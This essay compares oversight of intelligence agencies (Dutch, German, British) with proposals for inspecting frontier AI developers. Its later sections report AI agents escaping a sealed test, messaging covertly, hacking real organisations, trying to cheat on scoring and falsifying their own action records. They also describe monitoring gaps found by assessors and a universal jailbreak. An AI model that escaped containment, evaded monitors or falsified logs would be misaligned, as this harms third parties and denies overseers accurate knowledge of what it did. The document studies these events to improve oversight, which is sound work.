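Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm refusals prevent. The 60 lasting refusals are one request in 77, so if they were the only benefit, each would have to prevent, on average, harm at least 77 times as great as the burden of checking and delaying one request. Counting all 206 refusals lowers the figure to 22. The true threshold is probably lower still, because the services have little reason to submit requests they expect to fail. Protecting millions of customers' records could easily justify many short delays.

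The members have little time for each case. Staff prepare the cases, but if all three members read every request and worked a 40-hour week, they would have about 27 minutes per request. Some of the work is also unnecessary. TIB considered more than a quarter of its refusals of AIVD requests avoidable, because the AIVD had left out information or made similar slips. It partly blamed the AIVD's decision to do less legal checking itself.

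The technical seat matters because some requests omit information that a lawyer would not notice was missing. In one case the MIVD did not describe the specific technical risks of a hack, some of which TIB already knew about. TIB refused the request because neither the minister nor the board could judge the operation without that description.

### The agencies' complaint and Hubert's resignation

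The services complained that these rules were too slow and rigid for investigating foreign hackers. They had to get approval for each hack in advance, and the defence ministry argues that there is often no time for this, according to Blik op nieuws' *AIVD en MIVD krijgen met nieuwe dreigingsgerichte wet meer bevoegdheden*. The complaint is reasonable, because permission to hack one server is of little use if the target has moved to another by the time the permission arrives.

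Under the emergency procedure in Dutch law, a minister can give permission orally, the service can start at once, and TIB reviews the case afterwards. If TIB finds the permission unlawful, the service must destroy whatever it collected. The services used this procedure for 2.9% of requests in 2025, down from 5.7% in 2023. It works for a sudden threat but is awkward for an operation whose targets change every few days for months.

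In 2022 the government proposed a law that would move some control from TIB to CTIVD. Bert Hubert, TIB's technical member and a former AIVD employee, resigned over it. In *On my resignation as regulator of the Dutch intelligence and security services*, published on berthub.eu, he objected that the law would eliminate most of his role, which was to analyse technical risks. It would also remove many conditions on bulk interception and let the services run algorithms on the intercepted data without outside approval. As a board member, he could not criticise the bill in public.

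Hubert wrote that the services did what one would expect of them and stopped when TIB told them to; he did not accuse them of misconduct. His main argument was that a service has good reason to write clear requests when a board must approve its plans, because it does not get permission if it overloads or confuses the board. If it overloads a later reviewer, the operation continues. He doubted that such a reviewer could recruit enough technical experts, and warned that a government could weaken it by underfunding it.

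This argument for prior authorisation is persuasive, but it assumes that overloaded approvers will refuse requests. They might instead approve them with little scrutiny, especially if ministers are warning of an imminent attack.

### What the temporary law changed

The temporary law took effect on 1 July 2024 and covers investigations of countries with an offensive cyber programme, particularly Russia and China. The head of a service can now approve the first exploration of a target's computers. A service can also add a target's new devices or accounts to an approved operation without another request. Computable reports that CTIVD checks these decisions continuously and can stop an operation immediately. TIB still approves the main operations, but ministers can appeal against either body's binding decisions.

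CTIVD could not fully supervise the law until October 2025, fifteen months after it took effect, according to the ministers' letter *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025). The main problem was a shortage of secure premises, rather than the shortage of experts Hubert had expected. The government told the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house, that such premises were hard to find for a body with its own access to all the services' systems. In the meantime, the services made little or no use of several of the new powers, which limited the risk to the public but also meant they gained little of the speed they had asked for.

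Based on interviews inside the services, the ministers wrote that the law had made the services faster and given them a better view of hostile states. In a letter the same month, TIB (2025) said it had seen no significant extra results from hacking under the new law. TIB's assessment is more independent, but it sees only the results that the services report when they ask for a renewal. In their letters, the ministers and TIB both concluded that it was too early to judge. That is fair, since only 70 of the requests TIB reviewed in 2025 used the law.

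The right of appeal has had mixed effects. In May 2025 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, annulled one of TIB's refusals because the board had misunderstood the scope of the permission and how the service would reduce the data. Without a right of appeal, that mistake would have stood. But TIB now has to cover every legal point in a refusal in case the minister appeals, and it says this has slowed some decisions. The ministers complained that a few took more than four weeks, and want a legal deadline.

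A deadline is sensible if missing it counts as a refusal or sends the case to a judge. If silence counted as approval, a service could get permission by overloading TIB, and Hubert's incentive would be reversed.

Another case shows how involved an approver can become in an operation. TIB expected to refuse a renewal under the temporary law, and worried that a long-running operation would have to stop during an appeal. It suggested that the service apply under the ordinary law instead, and approved that request at once. This was probably good for national security, but somebody else should judge that operation afterwards.

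### The proposed Dutch law

The temporary law expires in 2028, and in August 2026 the government published a draft permanent replacement. The draft would extend the faster procedures to all countries and organisations that target the Netherlands, and move more checks from before an operation to during it. Nieuws.nl's *Nieuwe wet geeft inlichtingendiensten veel meer ruimte* reports exceptions for bulk interception, taking DNA and entering homes. EenVandaag's *Nieuwe spionagewet* reports that the services could use nearly all their powers against an "evident opponent" for a year without a separate request for each. Some other permissions would last six months instead of three.

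The bill would merge TIB and CTIVD into one body that could stop unlawful investigations, and a court would settle disputes. Both bodies had asked for a merger, but in September they judged the bill "not in balance" because it expanded the services' powers and reduced the safeguards (CTIVD (2026)). The defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, replies that she wants safeguards that always allow a check but still let her act quickly (Nieuws.nl's *Yeşilgöz*).

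Independent experts disagree too. Rowin Jansen, a scholar of national security law, told EenVandaag that the law needs to give the services more room because technology and the threat from Russia and China have changed. A few years earlier, he and a colleague had advised parliament in *Factsheet voorgenomen wijzigingen in de Wet op de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten 2017* that the services did not seem to lack any essential powers. Hubert told EenVandaag that TIB already approves 98% of requests to hack or tap, so the bill is mainly about reducing paperwork and letting investigations run longer. TIB's figures support the percentage, but they cannot show how many operations the services never proposed because approval would have come too late.

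A year's permission seems reasonable for a hacking unit of the Russian military, whose purpose nobody doubts, but it is riskier for a loosely organised group. It matters a great deal who decides that someone is an opponent, because a single mistake would expose someone wrongly labelled to almost every power the services have, for a year.

### Germany's Independent Control Council

Germany has already put approval and inspection in one body. In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint from foreign journalists about the BND, the foreign intelligence service. It held that the German constitution protects foreigners abroad from the service's surveillance, and that oversight of that surveillance was inadequate. As a Bundestag research paper summarises it, the court required a court-like body to make final decisions on the main steps of the surveillance, and an administrative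 body able to check the whole process by taking samples.

The Independent Control Council, which began work in January 2022, has two arms. According to interface, a German think tank, the court-like arm approves measures beforehand, and the administrative arm checks how the BND then collects and processes the data. GUARDINT's *Independent Control Council*, a database entry, lists 62 employees and a budget of €12 million. TIB had 17 employees and a budget of €2.15 million in 2025, but it does not have to carry out inspections.

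Combining the jobs in one body makes it easier to share information. The ordinary Dutch law, unlike the temporary one, does not provide for TIB and CTIVD to share what they find, although their work increasingly overlaps. A combined body can also act quickly on what an inspection finds, as Britain's commissioner did when he warned MI5 that his judges might reject its next warrant applications.

Britain's commissioner keeps approval and inspection in separate units to reduce the risk of bias. A law could also bar people from inspecting operations they helped to approve, and let inspectors publish their findings without the approvers' consent. Germany's council reports to a parliamentary panel but has no duty to tell the public what it finds, so outsiders have little chance of knowing whether its two arms ever disagree.

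### Publication as a power

Publishing reports is often the strongest power of an overseer that cannot give orders, but its value depends on who decides what to cut from them. In Britain the prime minister makes the cuts, whereas in Canada a government that strongly objects to publication must go to court. Canada's rule is better because the government has to justify secrecy to a judge.

Delay can weaken oversight as much as redaction does, as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has found. In the Netherlands, CTIVD's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, describes a dispute over the services' cyber security partnerships with companies. CTIVD told the heads of the services in December 2023 that it saw no legal basis for the partnerships, and told ministers in April 2024. They disagreed. CTIVD told parliament in a public letter in February 2025, fourteen months after it first raised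 the matter. The services later promised written rules for early 2026.

Private discussion can solve a problem without a row, so some delay before publication is worthwhile. A time limit would stop the delay from dragging on. After 90 days, for instance, the overseer could publish a summary with the disputed passages blacked out and a note of who objected.

Overseers can also tell the public that they are withholding something. At the start of its annual report, TIB discloses that there is a secret annex on "strategic operations", which parliament's intelligence committee can read. CTIVD numbers its investigation reports and lists number 80, about the AIVD's conduct towards a man called Nissi, even though its contents are secret. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a similar rule for records of decisions about AI. Under this rule, a record's existence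 may not be kept secret even if its content is, and anyone who withholds information must give a reason and a time limit.

An overseer could go further and publish a digital fingerprint of each secret report, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word. If the report came out years later, readers could use the code to check that nobody had rewritten it. If even a report's title would reveal an operation, the overseer could at least publish how many secret reports it wrote that year.

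### The bank supervisor's ladder

Bank supervisors have powers of increasing severity. They can ask for an explanation, demand a written plan, give a private warning and then issue a formal order. Many can also impose fines, remove managers or restrict a bank's business, and as a last resort they can withdraw its licence. Supervisors can therefore deal with a small problem without a public dispute, and the bank knows what will happen if it does nothing.

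Supervision gives the supervisor's staff a lot of discretion. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should use it only where no other kind of regulation would work and the aim is important enough to justify the risks of that discretion.

Credit Suisse shows how a ladder of penalties can fail. The bank went through years of scandals and losses before UBS took it over in a state-backed rescue in March 2023. By its own count, the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012. But FINMA could not impose fines, and withdrawing the licence of such a large bank would have caused the crisis FINMA was trying to prevent. The bank's managers could reasonably assume that FINMA would never use its most severe power. A supervisor needs penalties stronger than a reprimand that it can impose without causing a crisis,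 and it has to be willing to use them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop something "a claim, not a fact" until somebody has used or tested it. By December 2025 CTIVD had made no binding findings of unlawfulness under the temporary law, though it had discussed a few cases with the services. The services may have been behaving well, and CTIVD had only just begun to supervise the whole law. TIB, by contrast, refuses about four requests a week, so the services know it will use its power.

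Counting refusals is still a poor way to judge an overseer, because an overseer could refuse harmless requests to look tough. Rosenbacke and colleagues think it is more informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge. These include roughly 140 requests that TIB refused in 2025 and later approved in revised form.

### Matching the power to the harm

The power an overseer needs depends on how quickly harm happens and whether anyone can undo it. When harm is slow and reversible, the power to make recommendations may be enough. When it is fast and irreversible, even an overseer that can order a stop may act too late. A supervisor able to halt the training of an AI model would face the same problem. Stock exchanges deal with fast harm by setting a limit in advance and suspending trading when prices cross it. When an overseer gives permission, it could set similar limits that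 trigger a stop, and test beforehand that the stop works.

| Harm | Example | When to check | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible and slow | A service keeps unread records past their deletion date | Regular inspections | Recommend deletion and require a reply; publish if nothing changes |
| Reversible and fast | A faulty filter starts storing thousands of the wrong people's messages each hour | Continuously, with direct access to the system | Order an immediate stop and deletion |
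| Irreversible and slow | A service gradually shares sensitive data with foreign partners | Before the sharing starts and at each renewal, with inspections by different staff | Refuse permission or renewal |
| Irreversible and fast | A hack could disable a hospital's computers | Before it starts, with a tested automatic stop while it runs | Refuse permission, or grant it with fixed limits |

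## Inspecting frontier AI developers from the inside

A frontier AI developer is hard to oversee for some of the same reasons as an intelligence agency. Its newest models and training methods are secret, few people outside the industry can evaluate them, and its staff have signed confidentiality agreements. The lessons about access and skill therefore apply fairly well to AI developers too.

The comparison is weaker on who is in charge. A minister can order a spy agency to change and must answer to parliament for the agency, but a developer has private owners and no responsible minister. Unlike MI5, a developer also competes for customers. If it lets assessors in, it may lose a trade secret or suffer for a fault that its competitors have never let anyone look for.

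Inspection is also difficult because developers do not fully understand their own models and change their systems quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

Most outside assessors have never worked inside an AI developer. They usually test a model over the internet shortly before its release. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that this misses the risks from developers' own use of AI. Developers increasingly rely on agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to write code, run experiments and help train other models. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices.

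### Three weeks at Anthropic

The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent one employee to the developer Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. METR (2026) reported that he found several new weaknesses, although none seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model.

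Charnock and colleagues describe some of his findings. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing one setting removed the label. A bug also left subagents, the helpers an agent starts for itself, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed the bug within a day of hearing about it.

METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is the best argument for letting assessors inside. Testing the model from outside would not have revealed the flaw, and managers who didn't know about it could not have mentioned it in an interview.

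One person examined only part of the monitoring. METR's public account does not mention any test of whether staff review the monitors' warnings in time to prevent harm, or any formal procedure for escalating a finding if Anthropic had refused to act. METR (2026) says it gave its 26-page report to Anthropic and a redacted version to some of its own staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, gave the public more detail and also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI.

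METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In February, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think it adequately supported that conclusion.

### Six days at OpenAI

The next embedded assessment followed a serious incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Some of the agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not know about the attack as it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

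Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and how about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues to how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

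According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Assessors who test only models about to go on sale would never have seen it.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited the assessors back twice to answer their questions and fill gaps in the data. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and questioned nine researchers in some depth. METR praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

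But the assessors had only seven questions to answer, nearly all about how the agents had behaved and why. They were not to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems, or whether the company's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. They also did not examine whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else. In September, Reuters noted in *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI had not disclosed this until Reuters did.

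The assessors could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but could not fetch it themselves. How training had produced the behaviour was out of scope. Shortly before the visit, METR had proposed that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

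Three people could not read that many transcripts in six days, since most were extremely long. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. These agents overlooked data, invented differences between two datasets and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One summarised an agent's malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious or deceptive.

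The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign of deception by the assistants, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Graulich had a similar problem, although the BND technicians he relied on to understand the American search terms were not suspects.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, apparently as small experiments. The transcripts also left out a little under 10% of the relevant activity.

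OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except an agreed description of the scope and terms. METR stated that, apart from the cuts it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also said it had worried that a harsh report might deter other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this had affected its judgement calls on drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but its unusually frank account shows how capture can begin even at an organisation that takes no payment from the companies it assesses, because it still needs them to give it access.

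### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents across six runs. According to their prompts, the Claude models were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

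An inspector who read a random sample would probably have missed all of this. With six relevant runs in 141,006, the chance that a sample of 1,000 includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 4%

Four of the six runs belonged to the same incident. An incident confined to a single run has a 0.7% chance of being included in the sample. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six runs, an inspector would have to read about 55,000 transcripts. The formula would give about 70,000, but it slightly overstates the number needed when the sample is a large part of the whole. At five minutes each, reading the 55,000 would take one person roughly three years, and five minutes is far too short for a transcript of an agent that worked for ten hours or more.

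Anthropic therefore used AI to search, but the search missed some transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The outside investigation was useful before it began, because preparing for it made Anthropic recheck its files. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other incidents as serious.

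Such a search is hard to check by sampling the transcripts it passed as harmless. If an assessor reads 3,000 of them at random and finds no incidents, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contains an incident. In a set of 141,006, that could still mean up to 141 transcripts.

A better test is to hide transcripts with known faults among the others and count how many the search finds. Some of the faulty transcripts should show an agent explaining away its behaviour. Anthropic found that a new set of monitors would have missed the incident that worried it most, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

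In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to disregard signs that the systems were real. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but the need for one shows why a developer's first explanation should be checked independently. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

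### What to settle before the assessors arrive

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar employee-like access. A few laws now provide for outside evaluations or audits, but access this deep still depends on the companies' consent. Charnock and colleagues set out seven choices a developer and its assessors must make.

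| Choice | Options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any of the developer's systems and practices | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can reach, and whether models behave as intended |
| Information | Systems, staff, documents | All of them, with the same access as employees who do similar work, and reasons for any refusal |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
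| Timing | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all of these beforehand, with no payment tied to the findings |
| Disclosure | Nothing, a statement that the assessment happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months, and a published reply from the developer |
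| Escalation | No procedure, a senior employee, the board, or government | A named senior employee, then the board, with government as a later addition |

Assessors should be wary of high figures for monitoring coverage, because a tiny gap can matter a great deal if the most dangerous work happens in it. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but some of its main monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

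Continuous assessment would be expensive, since few people are qualified to do it. The case for it is that developers change their models, tools and monitoring so often that the findings of a periodic visit soon go out of date. It also stops developers from scheduling reviews for when they expect good results. One precedent is the American nuclear regulator, which stations at least two inspectors at each power plant. But assessors who share an office with a developer's staff for years may become too friendly with them. Charnock et al. suggest rotating the assessors, or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings.

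Until there are enough assessors, Charnock and colleagues would accept regular visits that last as long as the work requires. This is sensible because the OpenAI visit took three times as long as planned.

Developers worry that assessors will carry secrets to a competitor. They can reduce this risk with company laptops, limits on what assessors take away, and a waiting period before assessors may join a rival. Charnock and colleagues point out that an assessor under such restrictions could in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to leave for a rival at any time.

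Redaction may be harder to agree on. In an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data, published in November 2026, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk.

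Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, since publishing the details might increase the danger that METR was measuring, but a developer could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing.

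Charnock and colleagues propose that developers be allowed to remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and that assessors state whether the cuts affected their conclusions. Readers would then know if something important was missing, but not whether the cut was justified. A second assessor, whom the developer did not choose, could read the full version and publish an opinion on the findings and the cuts.

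The contract should also protect the assessors' tenure. A developer that can end the arrangement at any time has much the same power over its assessors as a president who can dismiss an oversight board at will. The contract could set a minimum term, require the developer to publish its reasons for ending it early, and let the assessors publish what they had found by then.

### How much an assessment can establish

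Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Level 1 was the best practice when they wrote in January 2026, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

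The two pilots were more in-depth than most earlier work, but neither covered a whole company or could rule out deception. In the OpenAI pilot, the company told the assessors that the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed nothing to contradict this.

The levels are useful because they make auditors state how much they took on trust. But the public may mistake them for safety ratings. A level 2 audit might show quite firmly that a company's safeguards are poor, while a level 1 audit of a careful company might show very little.

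Brundage and colleagues also want assessors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, a finding that monitors cover all of a company's agents would lapse when the company gave its staff a new programming tool. Somebody has to notice the change, which is another reason to have assessors at the company continuously.

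### Staff who talk to assessors

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak said the reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

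OpenAI replied that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no details of the violations. It said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who give away its secrets, and an employee whose job is to help investigators may honestly believe that the job allows them to share more than managers intended. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. On 22 October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. That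 is mildly reassuring, although some or all of the testing may have happened before the dismissals.

The dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to assessors, even if OpenAI was justified. The three researchers wrote that they feared colleagues had become less willing to disagree openly about safety. Such reluctance would seriously weaken an embedded assessment, in which Charnock and colleagues expect staff to tell assessors about undocumented practices, and sometimes about worries they have not raised with management. They also warn that people may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to places the assessors cannot see.

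Employees of Norway's intelligence services are legally obliged to give evidence to the EOS Committee, so it is difficult to blame them for answering its questions. A private assessor cannot compel an AI developer's staff to answer, so the developer has to give them permission. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows employees to share confidential information. It would be safer to tell each employee in writing which assessors they may talk to, about what, and which material needs approval first.

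The agreement should also cover what happens when a manager thinks someone has disclosed too much. A body outside management, such as a board committee, could review the case before any dismissal. The agreement could require the developer to tell the assessors whenever it disciplines a person who has helped them, and the assessors could publish the number of these cases. The assessors should also be able to interview staff without managers present and report what they learn without naming their sources.

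## Who would oversee frontier AI developers: the proposals compared

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them. Governments, legislators and the companies have proposed ways to make outside review more dependable, and a few public bodies already test models before release. In early December 2026 most of the American plans were still bills or drafts.

### Review by governments and their agencies

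American agencies currently test models only if the developer agrees. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 2 June that lets developers give the government early access to new models. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to devise secret tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to fall under the scheme. The government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft in May allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

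The NSA has the right skills for testing, since breaking into foreign computer systems is part of its job. But developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that classifying the tests may let the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public. Outsiders would then not know which models the government examines or what counts as failing.

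The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, also tests models by agreement. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) lists agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Hatheway doubts CAISI's independence, partly because it describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, calls CAISI's staff talented but thinks the politics of the Commerce Department have weakened the office.

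A June draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have written CAISI into law with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, gives the main oversight role to a new official. A House Science Committee (2026) bill on AI standards still relies on voluntary agreements. CAISI therefore has staff who can do the work but no authority to make developers cooperate.

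Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants compulsory review. His office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) said on the day Trump signed the order that it "lacks real teeth". His American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would make developers give the NSA their models before release, and information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would check whether the models could help someone carry out serious cyberattacks or develop or use chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to complete the review and could extend it by another 30.

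According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer could generally release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. This exception protects companies from an agency that never answers, but a developer could benefit from overloading the reviewer. As with the Dutch approval board, sending overdue cases to a judge would be safer.

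Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. But the bill might not have applied to that attack, which began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

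The European Commission has the strongest powers already in force. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the Commission selects. The panel can alert the Commission when it suspects that a model poses a risk across the EU, but only the Commission can act on the alert. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to examine the model.

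The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, Europe's law has much the same gap as the Kill Switch Act, and developers could hide their riskiest work from regulators by not selling it.

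Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has no legal power to demand a model or delay its release, but it can still find serious problems when developers cooperate. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes how the institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards that works for many kinds of request) and published the result. Publishing its findings makes the institute more useful to the public than a secret American test, but developers could withdraw its access at the next disagreement.

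### Secret knowledge and conflicts of interest

The case for the NSA is strongest where recognising the danger requires secret knowledge. An assessor who doesn't know which details of a weapon are secret may not notice that a model has supplied one. Gottheimer says outside testing organisations lack the security clearances and the capacity to replace the government.

But the government also buys AI models, and it has been fighting one of the leading developers in court. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

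According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August 2026 that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation by two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

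Gottheimer's bill would require Anthropic to submit its next model to the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, the department Anthropic has been suing. The evidence would be secret, so nobody outside could check whether the review was fair. Anthropic would suspect retaliation if the review went badly, and others would suspect that a more obliging competitor had passed as a reward. The NSA also hacks foreign computers, so it may prefer to keep a dangerous ability for its own use rather than have the developer remove it.

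Dividing the work would reduce this conflict without losing the NSA's knowledge. The NSA could write the secret tests and judge the answers, using the same tests for every developer. A body that neither buys models nor litigates against their makers would decide what to do about the results. A few of its members would need security clearances to check the NSA's reasoning.

### What Congress can do itself

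The Democrats won both chambers in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. From January they will be able to issue subpoenas, and they will probably need to, because writing to companies has not worked well. Leicht complains that legislators get replies that the companies' own employees soon disavow.

Legislators have a stronger electoral incentive to learn about AI than about intelligence, which Zegart found wins them few votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

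Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the Senate Democratic leadership contest on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on the idea. A joint committee could become as expert as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did, with a similar risk of its members becoming too fond of the technology.

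More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of incidents quickly. It would draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. These contacts would help it hear about an incident but would not give it the right to read a developer's logs.

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes a bipartisan commission of congressional leaders, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public and of business, including AI developers. It would have six months to produce an initial report on what the government should do, what duties developers should have, how information should flow and which international agreements are most urgent. Her precedents include the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of September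 11.

Such a commission would design oversight but not carry it out. Baird accepts that some steps can't wait for the commission, and wants Congress to require embedded reviewers and government safety reviews immediately. The proposal to seat developers on the commission is less convincing. Developers know things the other members don't, but they could share that knowledge as witnesses without voting on their own obligations.

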